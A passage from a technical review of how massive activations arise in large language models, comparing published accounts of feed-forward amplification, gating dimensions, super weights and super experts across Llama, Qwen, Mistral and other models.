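The feed-forward result is harder to reconcile with the claim that one block is the only source, because large values still appeared on the first token in Qwen3-4B after the feed-forward block of layer 7 was deleted. Shi and colleagues suggest that earlier parts of the network can briefly produce raised values and that the feed-forward block is needed to sustain them. That explanation doesn't fit well with a running sum, where a value stays until later blocks cancel it. After the deletion, some other block must have written the large values, and others must have cancelled them. The published plots can't identify these blocks because they show the hidden state only after whole layers.

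A later block may compensate for the missing one. Without the feed-forward block in layer 7, the first token leaves that layer much as it was just before the block. Whatever normally triggers the block is therefore still present, and a later block with similar weights could respond to it. Some models do have more than one early block that writes large values, including Qwen2.5-7B (layers 4 and 5) and LLaMA2-70B (layers 3 and 9). However, Sun, Canziani and colleagues examined the weights of every feed-forward block in LLaMA2-7B and found the capacity for extreme amplification only in the blocks that write the massive activations or cancel them. If Qwen3-4B is similar, none of its middle blocks could fully replace the missing one on its own.

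Several blocks could still build up a large value together. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model with no feed-forward blocks, and its values grew gradually over many layers to as much as 637, compared with 3,818 in their standard model. However, the model without feed-forward blocks could learn this behaviour throughout training, while Qwen3-4B lost its block after training and could not adapt.

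The large values might also be a side effect of deleting the block. Without the massive activation, RMSNorm no longer shrinks the first token's other entries, and the block's ordinary output is missing too. Later blocks may respond to these unusual inputs with large outputs that they would not produce in the intact model. In that case, the values after the deletion would not be evidence of where massive activations normally come from.

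Shi and colleagues call the activations both "massive" and "elevated" but give no numbers, so readers can't tell whether the values are closer to 50 or 5,000, which would mean very different things.

Recording each block's output after the deletion would show which block wrote the new values and whether it used the same spike dimensions. Removing only the large entries from the intermediate state is a much smaller change than deleting a block, and Raman and colleagues report that it eliminates practically all massive activations in a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model and in GPT-2. This is weak evidence against compensation, however, because they seem to have removed such entries wherever they found them, in late layers as well as early ones. If another block had taken over, they would probably have removed its large entries too.

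In Llama-3.2-1B, Mao and colleagues changed one entry in the first token's input to the feed-forward block of layer 2 and left all other entries and tokens alone. Changing the entry from 8.8 to −25 eliminated the massive activations. Setting it to zero was probably not enough. They swept the entry through a range of values and measured the average share of attention that the first token received in the next layer. This share stayed near its normal level of 0.89 while the entry was above about −2.5, and dropped to 0.46 only when the entry was −7.5 or lower. They showed the massive activations themselves only for +25 and −25, but the attention results suggest that the other entries can make the block produce massive activations even without the large one. A strongly negative entry may prevent this by counteracting the other entries.

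To test whether the block is sufficient by itself, Mao and colleagues gave it random vectors that had never passed through the rest of the model. The block produced massive activations when they moved the largest value of such a vector into the position that normally holds the 8.8, but not when they moved it into either of two other positions. The feed-forward block of layer 2 can therefore produce massive activations without attention if it receives a suitable input.

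In an intact model, the feed-forward block is the source of the large value in the sense that its recorded output contains it. Compensation by other blocks can't affect this record, because nothing has been removed. It is uncertain whether only that block could produce large values, since in Qwen3-4B other blocks apparently can when it is removed, at least temporarily.

### The role of attention

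Every early block that Sun, Canziani and colleagues identified as a source of massive activations is a feed-forward block. They point out that attention blocks could in principle produce large outputs too, and in Qwen3-14B an attention block cancels the massive activations in the last layer.

The first token attends only to itself, so attention multiplies its normalized input by the value and output matrices, which is the same linear operation on every text. Doubling that input therefore only doubles the output, whereas doubling the feed-forward block's input can quadruple its output. Gu and colleagues also note that the first token's hidden state at any depth depends only on its own embedding.

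The attention block in the emergence layer runs before the massive activation appears, but Shi and colleagues still saw an attention sink on the first token in layer 7 of Qwen3-4B. They conclude that something about the token's vector was already drawing attention before its values became massive.

Attention also contributes to massive activations by changing the direction of the first token's vector. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that early attention blocks turn this vector toward the direction that the feed-forward block amplifies. Even a small change can determine whether the block amplifies the vector.

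Position also explains why ordinary words need attention to become spike tokens. The same word usually becomes a spike token at the start of a text but rarely does later, even though its embedding is the same in both places. The feed-forward block processes each token separately, and Llama models use position information only inside the attention blocks. In LLaMA2-7B, where the massive activations appear in layer 2, any difference between a word at the start of a text and the same word in the middle must therefore come from the attention blocks of layers 1 and 2.

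## How does a feed-forward block produce such large values?

Raman and colleagues found that almost all of the spike in Llama-3.2-3B comes from a single product in the intermediate state, with a value of −499. The block's two largest outputs are 328 and 303, which suggests that the down-projection weights carrying this product to the hidden state are roughly 0.6 to 0.7 in magnitude.

These numbers don't explain why one token triggers the jump but its neighbours don't, or why the large values always appear in the same few dimensions in the same proportions. Sun, Canziani and colleagues derive an explanation from the weights, mainly those of LLaMA2-7B. Mao and colleagues dispute one of its assumptions and trace the outcome to a single dimension of the block's input.

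### The output as a quadratic form

Let $x$ be a token's normalized vector on entering the block. Let $g_i$ and $u_i$ be row $i$ of the gate and up projections, and let $D_{ki}$ be the down-projection weight that links intermediate entry $i$ to hidden-state dimension $k$. The block's output on dimension $k$ is then

$$y_k = \sum_i D_{ki}\,\text{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)$$

Without the SiLU function, this would be simple algebra. SiLU barely changes large positive numbers, so it may be possible to ignore it for the tokens that matter. To check, Sun, Canziani and colleagues ran LLaMA2-7B on 1,024 sentences from C4, a large collection of web text, and compared each token's gate vector before and after SiLU. For spike tokens, neither its direction nor its length changed much. They call this a "near-identity" regime. Leaving SiLU out gives

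$$y_k \approx \sum_i D_{ki}\,(g_i \cdot x)(u_i \cdot x) = x^\top U_k\, x, \qquad U_k = \sum_i D_{ki}\, g_i u_i^\top$$

Each output dimension $k$ has its own matrix $U_k$, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns in LLaMA2-7B. The number in row $a$ and column $b$ is the weight on the product of input entries $a$ and $b$. The output is the sum of these weighted products, which is called a quadratic form. Because each term multiplies two input entries, doubling the input quadruples the output.

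Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the same algebra for feed-forward blocks that have a gate but no SiLU, where it is exact. They point out that part of each matrix has no effect. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part $A$, for which $A^\top = -A$. Since $x^\top A x$ is a single number, it equals its own transpose, $x^\top A^\top x$, which is $-x^\top A x$. Only zero is equal to its own negative, so the antisymmetric part always contributes zero. This leaves the symmetric part:

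$$S_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(U_k + U_k^\top\right)$$

A symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which it only stretches, shrinks or flips a vector. The factor for each direction is its eigenvalue. If $v_j$ are the eigenvectors, each of length one, and $\lambda_j$ are their eigenvalues, then

$$x^\top S_k\, x = \sum_j \lambda_j\,(v_j \cdot x)^2$$

The output on dimension $k$ is therefore a weighted sum of squares, and each square measures how far the input extends along one direction.

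### One dominant direction

For an ordinary dimension of LLaMA2-7B, no eigenvalue stands out. For a spike dimension, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found one eigenvalue that is orders of magnitude larger than the others. Keeping only that term gives

$$y_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot x)^2$$

where $\lambda_k$ is now the dominant eigenvalue for dimension $k$ and $s$ is its eigenvector. They also found that $s$ is nearly the same for all the spike dimensions. They call it the trigger direction and describe the block as a "directional quadratic amplifier".

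In other Llama models too, the spike dimensions coincide with the dimensions whose $U_k$ matrices are large. The researchers measured the size of each $U_k$ by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In Llama-3-8B, dimensions 788, 1384 and 4062 have especially large $U_k$ norms. The first two are also the spike dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B.

The dominant eigenvalue and the shared direction both follow from a pattern in the weights. For the spike dimensions, a few intermediate entries have unusually large down-projection weights, and the gate and up rows of those entries are nearly collinear, meaning that they point along almost the same line. To see why this matters, consider what a single intermediate entry $i$ contributes to $S_k$. That contribution has at most two eigenvalues other than zero:

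$$\frac{D_{ki}}{2}\left(g_i \cdot u_i \pm |g_i|\,|u_i|\right)$$

If the two rows are perpendicular, the eigenvalues are equal in size and opposite in sign, so neither dominates. If the rows point the same way, one eigenvalue is $D_{ki}|g_i||u_i|$, its eigenvector is the direction the rows share, and the other eigenvalue is zero. Every dimension this entry feeds gets the same matrix multiplied by a different down-projection weight. One strong intermediate entry can therefore give all the spike dimensions the same trigger direction. Where several strong entries contribute, as in LLaMA2-7B, their rows must also lie along roughly the same line.

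The rows can also point in opposite directions along that line, as they seem to in Llama-3.2-3B, where the gate value was positive and the up value negative. This changes the sign of the eigenvalue but not the rest of the argument.

Training itself may make these rows more alike. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports that the similarity between gate and up weights rises steadily during pretraining. It attributes the rise to weight decay, a common training penalty that keeps weights small.

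### From direction to size

A token can't trigger the block just by having a long vector, because RMSNorm gives all vectors a standard length first. If the next matrices absorb RMSNorm's learned weights, as in Sun, Canziani and colleagues' derivation, every normalized vector has length $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the model's width (the number of dimensions in its hidden state). Since $s$ has length one, $s \cdot x$ equals $\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the input and the trigger direction. Squaring this gives

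$$y_k \approx \lambda_k\, d \cos^2\theta$$

The paper gives the last step as $\lambda_k \sqrt{d}\cos\theta$. This appears to be a mistake, because the previous line squares the whole projection, so both $\sqrt{d}$ and $\cos\theta$ should be squared.

To see how much the square matters, suppose the width is 4,096 and one intermediate entry has gate and up rows both equal to $s$. If its down-projection weight on dimension $k$ is 1, the eigenvalue is also 1.

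- For a token with a cosine of 0.5, the gate and up values are both 64 × 0.5 = 32, and the output is 32 × 32 = 1,024.
- For a token with a cosine of 0.02, both values are 1.28, and the output is about 1.6.

The first token's cosine is 25 times as large as the second's, but its output is 625 times as large. Without the squares, the formula would give 32 and 1.28, neither of which would count as massive.

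A cosine of 0.02 is about what one would expect from a token unrelated to the trigger direction, because in 4,096 dimensions the cosine between a random vector and any fixed direction is typically around 1/64, or 0.016. The average output for random vectors is $\lambda_k$, and the output for a perfectly aligned vector is 4,096 times that. A block can therefore respond very strongly to one direction and still produce ordinary values for nearly all tokens.

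The formula also gives a rough lower limit on the eigenvalue in LLaMA2-7B. Since the squared cosine can't exceed 1, an output of 2,622 requires an eigenvalue of at least 2,622/4,096, or about 0.64.

Several of the regularities from earlier sections now have an explanation. Few dimensions are affected because few of the matrices $S_k$ have a large eigenvalue. The affected dimensions rise together because they all respond to the same direction. Their ratios are fixed because the angle cancels when one output is divided by another:

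$$\frac{y_k}{y_l} \approx \frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_l}$$

The measurements from LLaMA2-7B fit this well, since the ratio is almost the same on both spike tokens. The values on one token were about 3.3 times as large as on the other. According to the formula, this requires a cosine only about 1.8 times as large, because the output depends on the square of the cosine.

### Does the gate leave its input unchanged?

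The derivation relies on the approximation that SiLU leaves the gate vector unchanged. Mao and colleagues tested this in six models, using the same two measures as Sun, Canziani and colleagues. These are the cosine similarity between the gate vector before and after SiLU, and the ratio of its length after SiLU to its length before. Both should be close to 1 if the approximation is good. They averaged the results over the first tokens of random token sequences.

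| Model | Cosine similarity | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that only LLaMA2-7B approximately meets the condition, though DeepSeek's model comes close enough that the count depends on the threshold. In QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, SiLU clearly changes the gate vector a great deal, so the near-identity assumption doesn't hold for the whole vector.

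It's less clear that the failure matters for massive activations, because both measures cover thousands of intermediate entries and only a few of those produce the large values. Suppose a gate vector has one entry of 14, a hundred entries of −5 and zeros everywhere else. SiLU shrinks each −5 to about −0.03, so the cosine similarity is 0.29 and the length ratio 0.27, which looks like a clear failure. But SiLU leaves the 14 almost unchanged, and a large positive entry like that is the kind that could produce a massive activation.

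The formula can be inaccurate because the matrix $U_k$ adds up contributions from all intermediate entries, including those that SiLU shrinks. It can therefore include large terms that are missing from the block's actual output. These terms are harmless if the shrunken entries have small down-projection weights on the spike dimensions, but the formula could be badly wrong if those weights are large. Repeating the test on only the entries that feed the spike dimensions would show which is the case.

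At least one such entry behaves as the derivation requires. The gate value of 13.67 in Llama-3.2-3B is so large that SiLU changes it by only about one part in a million. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined an intermediate entry in LLaMA2-7B whose gate and up rows have exceptionally large norms. For each token, it measured the entry's up value and the cosine similarity between the token's normalized input and the entry's gate row. The first token had a high positive similarity and a very large up value, while later tokens had low similarity or a negligible up value. The gate therefore activates this entry for the first token and mostly suppresses it for the others.

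The gate also affects how fast the output can grow. SiLU has no upper limit, so the gate value can increase along with the up value, and their product can grow with the square of the input. A sigmoid gate never exceeds 1, so the product can grow only in proportion to the input. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports that models trained with a sigmoid gate had much smaller outliers than models trained with SiLU. This supports the view that the gate supplies one of the two growing factors, although changing the gate function also changes what else the model learns in training.

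### A single gating dimension

Mao and colleagues also object that the quadratic account describes the weights but explains little about the tokens, so they examined the block's input. They gave Llama-3.2-1B five random sequences of five tokens each, with no start token. In one sequence, the first token, the Czech word "stejně", developed massive activations, while the other four did not.

On the first token, dimension 894 of 2,048 had a value of 8.8, while all the others stayed below 2. On the other four tokens, the same dimension had values of 0.8, −0.8, 0.3 and 1.0. Mao and colleagues call this dimension the "massive activation gating channel", or gating dimension here.

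To find the gating dimension in other models, they averaged the block's inputs over several random sequences, separately for first and second tokens, and looked for the dimension where the two averages differed most. The sign of the difference shows whether the value must be high or low for massive activations to appear.

| Model | Gating dimension | Needed value | Main down-projection columns |
|---|---|---|---|
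| Llama-3.2-1B | 894 | High | 1 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 310 | High | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 717 | High | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1395 | Low | 3 |
| QwQ-32B | 4626 | Low | 2 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 2 | Low | 2 |

In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations occur on dimensions 1415 and 2533. The gating dimension is not one of these spike dimensions, so the block reads one part of the vector and writes to another. In QwQ-32B, several of the dimensions that differed most were themselves spike dimensions, so the researchers added a rule to their method. They went through the ten largest differences and chose the first dimension that was not a spike dimension, which was 4626.

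The evidence that the dimension has an effect in Llama-3.2-1B comes from the swap test with random vectors mentioned earlier, since a large difference between tokens doesn't prove an effect. Mao and colleagues drew the size of each entry in these vectors from a Pareto distribution, which produces mostly small values and a few very large ones, and gave each entry a random sign.

Swapping the largest value into dimension 894 made the block produce massive activations, but swapping it into dimension 0 or 1742 did not. All three versions contained the same set of numbers, so the result must depend on where the largest one was.

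The researchers repeated the test with three settings of the distribution's shape parameter. A lower setting makes extreme values more likely. As they lowered it from 5 to 1, the largest output rose from about 40 to about 400. At 5, the test didn't produce massive activations by the usual threshold of 100, although the larger values still followed dimension 894. The increase fits the idea that a larger value in the gating dimension gives a larger output, but the shape parameter also changes the other entries, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that one value.

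Two control positions are a small sample from a vector of 2,048 entries. Mao and colleagues' analysis of the weights partly compensates for this because it covers every input dimension.

### What happens as one dimension grows

Mao and colleagues proved a theorem about what a gated feed-forward block does when a single input dimension becomes very large. Let $m$ be that dimension and $t$ its value, and hold all the other entries fixed. As $t$ grows toward positive infinity, the output approaches

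$$y \approx t^2 \sum_i \alpha_i\, \omega_i$$

Here $\omega_i$ is column $i$ of the down projection, rescaled to length one. The coefficient $\alpha_i$ depends only on the weights:

$$\alpha_i = \begin{cases} g_{im}\, u_{im}\, |D_i| & \text{if } g_{im} > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } g_{im} \le 0 \end{cases}$$

where $g_{im}$ and $u_{im}$ are the weights that connect input dimension $m$ to intermediate entry $i$, and $|D_i|$ is the original length of column $i$.

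In the proof, the gate value for entry $i$ is $g_{im}t$ plus a constant from the other input entries, which matters less as $t$ grows. If $g_{im}$ is positive, the gate value becomes a large positive number, which SiLU leaves almost unchanged. If $g_{im}$ is negative, SiLU brings the gate value close to zero, so the entry contributes almost nothing. The up value is $u_{im}t$ plus another constant. Multiplying the two gives roughly $g_{im}u_{im}t^2$ for each entry with positive $g_{im}$, and the down projection adds up its columns, weighted by these products.

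The output therefore grows with the square of the gating dimension, but it becomes a mix of down-projection columns in fixed proportions. If most of that mix's magnitude is on the spike dimensions, the block produces massive activations there.

In Llama-3.2-1B the mix is almost a single column. Mao and colleagues calculated each column's share of the "energy", which is its squared coefficient $\alpha_i^2$ divided by the sum of all the squared coefficients. When dimension 894 is the one that grows, one of the 8,192 columns has 0.9998 of the energy, and the full mix points within about 0.3 degrees of that column's direction.

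They then calculated how concentrated the coefficients would be for each of the 2,048 input dimensions, using an entropy-based scale that runs from 0 for an even spread to about 9.011 for a single column. Dimension 894 scored 9.009, the highest of all, while the average was 2.9. A dimension could score highly even if its coefficients were all tiny, so the evidence that dimension 894 can produce large outputs comes from the swap test.

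In the other five models, two or three columns share most of the energy. They have very similar shapes, with their largest weights on the same few output dimensions, so adding them preserves the pattern. Mao and colleagues selected these columns partly by requiring a cosine similarity above 0.9, ignoring sign, with the block's average output on first tokens. This requirement links the theorem's columns to what the models produce.

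That link matters because the theorem describes a limit that no model reaches. RMSNorm prevents any entry in Llama-3.2-1B from exceeding $\sqrt{2048}$, or about 45, times its learned weight, and the measured value was only 8.8. Whether 8.8 is large enough for the limiting formula to be accurate has to be measured.

### Why the sign matters

If $t$ becomes a large negative number instead, the gate opens the intermediate entries with a negative $g_{im}$ and closes those with a positive one. The output still grows with $t^2$, but it consists of a different set of columns, so a column that produces massive activations at one extreme is absent at the other. This is why each model has its own gating direction, with high values needed in the three Llama-based models and low values in the other three.

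A quadratic form without a gate can't reproduce this, because it gives the same output for $x$ and $-x$. Pearce and colleagues note that the sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary in such a form. An input that points strongly against the eigenvector therefore produces as large an output as one that points just as strongly along it.

In the illustrative example, a token with a cosine of −0.5 to the trigger direction would have gate and up values of −32. The quadratic formula multiplies them and gives 1,024, the same as for a cosine of 0.5. In the real block, SiLU turns the gate value of −32 into practically zero, so the output is also practically zero.

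The intervention on dimension 894 shows the same asymmetry. The first token had massive activations when the dimension's value was 25 and none when it was −25. The gate therefore determines which sign along the trigger direction produces massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues apply their formula only to spike tokens, for which the important gate entries are already open, so it can be accurate for those tokens. But it can't explain why a token pointing the opposite way would have no massive activations.

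### A direction or a single dimension?

The two accounts agree on much of the mechanism. In both, the output grows with the square of some quantity in the input, and a few down-projection columns determine which output entries become large. They also explain the fixed ratios the same way. When one intermediate entry dominates, the ratio $\lambda_k/\lambda_l$ in the first account equals $D_{ki}/D_{li}$, the ratio between two weights in the same down-projection column.

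Even the dispute over SiLU is narrower than it first appears. Mao and colleagues' theorem also relies on SiLU leaving large positive values unchanged. The difference is that it applies this only to the entries that the gate opens and removes the others, whereas Sun, Canziani and colleagues treat all the entries as open. For a single dominant intermediate entry $i$, one formula covers both cases:

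$$y_k \approx D_{ki}\,\text{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)$$

If $g_i \cdot x$ is large and positive and the two rows are collinear, the expression reduces to the eigenvalue formula. If one input entry accounts for most of both dot products, it reduces to the square of a single dimension, as Mao and colleagues describe. If $g_i \cdot x$ is strongly negative, the output is close to zero.

The two accounts still differ on how much of the input matters. A direction generally involves all 4,096 entries of a vector (2,048 in Llama-3.2-1B), while a gating dimension is a single entry. The swap test can't decide between them. If the trigger direction has a large component on dimension 894 and small ones on dimensions 0 and 1742, moving a large value to dimension 894 increases $s \cdot x$ far more than moving it to dimension 0 or 1742. Both accounts therefore predict the result that Mao and colleagues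 obtained.

Part of the difference comes from how each group treats RMSNorm's learned weights. Sun, Canziani and colleagues absorb them into the gate and up projections, so a heavily weighted dimension appears as a large component of the trigger direction. Mao and colleagues keep them in the input, so the same dimension appears as a large entry in the token's input vector. Shi and colleagues found that these weights matter a good deal in Qwen3-4B.

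Some evidence suggests that the rest of the vector matters even in Llama-3.2-1B. In the sweep described earlier, the first token lost much of its attention when dimension 894 was lowered to somewhere between −2.5 and −7.5. If the gate closes at that point, the other entries together contribute as much as a value between 2.5 and 7.5 on dimension 894 would. The normal value of 8.8 would then supply only about 55% to 80% of the gate's input. This estimate is rough because attention is an indirect measure of massive activations, but it suggests that dimension 894 is the largest contributor and not the only one.

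Mao and colleagues acknowledge that a few models behave more diffusely and may need an account with several gating dimensions. Llama-3.2-3B, which was not among their six models, looks like such a case, because no single entry of its block's input stands out. A trigger direction can also describe this case, because many moderate entries can add up to a large dot product. A single gating dimension is the special case where one entry contributes most of that sum.

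## Which weights are responsible?

Both accounts of the mechanism trace massive activations to a few entries of the intermediate state. The weights responsible for each entry are the rows of the gate and up matrices that compute it and the column of the down-projection matrix that multiplies it. In Llama-3-8B, the largest entry has index 2427, so its weights are row 2427 of the gate and up matrices and column 2427 of the down-projection matrix.

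### The rows behind the largest entries

Oh and colleagues gave each model the start token, ranked the entries of the emergence layer's intermediate state by magnitude, and selected the rows of the gate and up matrices that compute the top $k$ entries. They call these rows the "top-k massive weights", although the ranking uses the size of the entries, not the weights. Each row in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 weights, so taking five rows from each matrix gives 2 × 5 × 4,096 = 40,960 weights, or about 0.0005% of the model. In Llama-3.1-405B the share is about 0.00004%.

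The researchers then ran two opposite experiments. In the first, they set the top five rows of each matrix to zero. In the second, they kept those five and zeroed the rest, which in Llama-3-8B means 14,331 of 14,336 rows. They measured average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests and average perplexity on three collections of text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. A value of 8 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

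| Model | Accuracy: intact | Top 5 zeroed | Only top 5 kept | Perplexity: intact | Top 5 zeroed | Only top 5 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 73.0% | 39.4% | 71.0% | 8.2 | 122.7 | 21.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 80.1% | 38.9% | 59.4% | 5.4 | 7,707 | 6.9 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 81.3% | 38.1% | 76.4% | 3.6 | 1,135 | 5.8 |

Guessing would score about 40% on average across the five tests, because two of them mostly offer four answers per question and the other three offer two. Zeroing the top five rows brings all three models down to that level. Zeroing thousands of other rows does much less damage, so not every change to these matrices breaks the models.

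Llama-3-70B loses far more accuracy than the other two models when only the top five rows are kept. The measured damage depends a good deal on the test. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the model's score falls from 64.2% to 25.6%, which is close to guessing, but on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, it falls only from 85.3% to 83.9%. Its perplexity barely rises. In Llama-3-8B, by contrast, accuracy barely falls but perplexity rises to two and a half times its original value.

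The number of rows that matter also varies. In Llama models of up to 13 billion parameters, keeping a single row in each matrix was nearly enough to preserve accuracy, but models with 70 billion or more needed about 30 rows. Zeroing three rows noticeably harmed every Llama model. Mixtral's accuracy declined considerably when the researchers zeroed 50 rows, but the model did not break down completely. Phi-3-medium and the Gemma-2 models were much more resistant.

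Oh and colleagues' tests show which rows a trained model needs in order to work. A row can be essential even if little of the learning in pretraining went into it, so the tests don't establish the researchers' conclusion that pretraining concentrates its learning on the massive weights.

Fine-tuning can also make a model much less dependent on these rows. The same researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B while randomly switching off weights in the top five rows, often at first and then less frequently. When they then zeroed the top three rows, the model fine-tuned with a method called DoRA had an accuracy of 72.7%, compared with 40.3% for a model fine-tuned the same way without the random switching. With the more common LoRA method, the benefit was much smaller (47.7% against 40.4%). The accuracy results don't establish whether the more robust model still produces massive activations in some other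 way or has learned to work without them.

### A single weight

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, narrowed the search to individual entries of the down projection. Their method needs only one prompt. For every layer, they plotted the largest magnitude entering the down projection and the largest one leaving it. In Llama-7B, from Meta's first generation of Llama models, both plots spike at layer 3. The largest input is entry 7003 and the largest output is on dimension 3968, so the weight that connects them is at row 3968 and column 7003. If $z$ is the intermediate state and $D$ the down projection, one product dominates the output:

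$$y_{3968} \approx D_{3968,\,7003}\; z_{7003}$$

Yu and colleagues call this weight a "super weight". After finding one, they removed it and repeated the search until the largest activations had mostly disappeared. Most of the models they examined had three super weights or fewer, and Phi-3-mini had the most, with six.

Setting the one super weight in Llama-7B to zero reduced average accuracy on seven tests from 70.1% to 35.1% and raised perplexity on WikiText from 5.67 to 1,211. As a control, the researchers zeroed the 7,000 largest other weights in the model. Some of these were larger than the super weight, but accuracy fell only to 69.2% and perplexity rose only to 6.08. Removing the super weight also shifted the model's predictions toward common words and punctuation. Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without the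 super weight, the model's top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the removal in five models, using coordinates from Yu and colleagues. Perplexity rose to 3,543 in Phi-3-mini and above 40,000 in two OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI. In Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B it became infinite. The choice of measure matters here too. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose to 42,024, but it still answered 60.5% of the questions on an easy science test correctly, down from 73.3%.

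In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest weights in the down projections instead, which had no effect. They take this as evidence that not all language models have super weights, but in at least one of the five, Llama-3.2-1B, they seem to have removed the wrong weights. They had chosen the weights by size, which Yu and colleagues had already shown to be a poor guide to which weights are super weights. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) searched Llama-3.2-1B for activation spikes and found four super weights, all in column 1417 of layer 2. Removing them made the model's output repetitive and uninformative.

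Yu and colleagues say that the super weight is always in an early layer, but they list one in layer 25 of OLMo-7B's 32 layers. That model also has three in earlier layers (2, 3 and 8).

### Super experts

In a mixture-of-experts model such as Mixtral, a researcher can remove one expert and leave the rest of the layer working. Oh and colleagues report that expert 4 receives Mixtral's start token in layer 2. Su and colleagues identified the same expert, which they call "Layer 1 Expert 3" because they count layers and experts from 0. Its largest output had a magnitude of 5,600, while no other expert in the model exceeded 302.

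Su and colleagues call such blocks "super experts". To qualify, an expert must be in a layer where massive activations form, and its largest output must be above the 99.5th percentile for all experts and more than a tenth of the model's maximum. They tested how important super experts are by skipping them whenever the router selected them. Skipping Mixtral's one super expert reduced average accuracy on nine tests from 67.8% to 49.4%, whereas skipping a random expert made practically no difference.

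Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts, and three of them are super experts, one each in layers 2, 3 and 4. Their largest outputs were 744, 540 and 430, while the next expert reached only 63.5. The massive activations grow in steps as the first token passes through the three layers. Skipping the super expert in one layer removed that layer's contribution, and skipping all three eliminated the massive activations. With all three skipped, the model's score on a set of competition-style math problems fell from 88% to 1.4% when it reasoned step by step. In nearly every answer, it repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

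Skipping an expert also removes its ordinary output, so the damage might have had little to do with the massive activations. Two tests make this less likely. Su and colleagues removed one down-projection weight from each of the three super experts, and the model again produced repetitive text. All three weights are in row 940, so the three experts write their large values to the same dimension. The researchers also skipped three experts in the last layer that produce extreme outputs but play no part in forming massive activations. Perplexity rose only from 8.70 to 8.71, compared with 59.86 when they skipped the super experts, so an extreme output is evidently not enough to make an expert important.

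DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, fits the pattern less well. Su and colleagues list ten super experts, from layer 9 to layer 36 of its 61 layers. Five are "shared" experts, which process every token regardless of the router, so routing can't be the whole explanation in this model. The experts' outputs also vary greatly. The two largest were 616 and 536, but the tenth was only 67, just above the threshold of 61.6, so some experts may contribute little. Skipping all ten cut average accuracy on five hard tests from 75.6% to 1.8%, but the researchers did not skip them one at a time, so the result doesn't show how much each one contributes.

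*Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) applies the same criterion to Qwen models and to gpt-oss, a family of open-weight models from OpenAI. On raw text, every super expert it identifies has its largest output at the first position.

### The same numbers in different papers

Several groups have published the positions of the weights they consider responsible. The table compares the columns that other researchers found with the two largest intermediate entries that Oh and colleagues list.

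| Model | Emergence layer | Oh and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Mao and colleagues | Su and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2 | 7890, 10411 | 7890 | 10411, 7890 | 7890 (in LLaVA-1.5-7B) |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4 | 7678, 8811 | 7678 | – | – |
| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 2427, 198 | – | 2427, 198 (in DeepSeek's version of Llama-3.1-8B) | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | – | – | 1417 | 1417 |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 7310, 8572 | 7310 | – | – |
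| Phi-3-mini | 3 | 808, 340 | 808 | – | – |

LLaVA-1.5-7B is a text-and-image model whose language part derives from LLaMA2-7B. Su and colleagues found two super weights in it, both in column 7890. Their rows, 1415 and 2533, correspond to the two spike dimensions of LLaMA2-7B, so a single intermediate entry feeds both dimensions.

These matches can't be due to chance, because the intermediate state of LLaMA2-7B has 11,008 entries, which makes about 61 million possible pairs. But some matches are more informative than others. Oh and colleagues looked for the largest entries of the intermediate state, and Yu and colleagues in effect did the same when they plotted the largest input to the down projection. Their agreement confirms that both groups measured correctly and that the result doesn't depend on the prompt, but little else.

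The match with Mao and colleagues is stronger evidence because they used a different method. They started from the gating dimension and calculated from the weights which columns would dominate. This calculation ranked columns 7890 and 10411 among the top three of 11,008, before a comparison with the block's measured output narrowed the selection. The weights alone nearly predict the result, but the researchers had to run the model to find the gating dimension.

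*Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about LLaMA2-7B by looking for unusual weights. In layer 2, outliers in the gate and up projections produce extreme intermediate values, and outliers in the down projection pass them on to dimensions 1415 and 2533. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found the same combination of large down-projection weights and matching rows, which explains the amplification.

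Some of the matches reflect shared ancestry, so each of these pairs of models is better counted as one finding than as two. Separate training runs put massive activations on different dimensions, yet DeepSeek's model and Llama-3-8B share both of their top entries. That would be unlikely unless Llama-3.1-8B had inherited its weights from Llama-3-8B. Entry 7310 is also the largest in Mixtral's expert 4, and dimension 2070 is both a spike dimension of Mixtral and the row of Mistral-7B's super weight. The simplest explanation is that Mistral built Mixtral from a copy of Mistral-7B.

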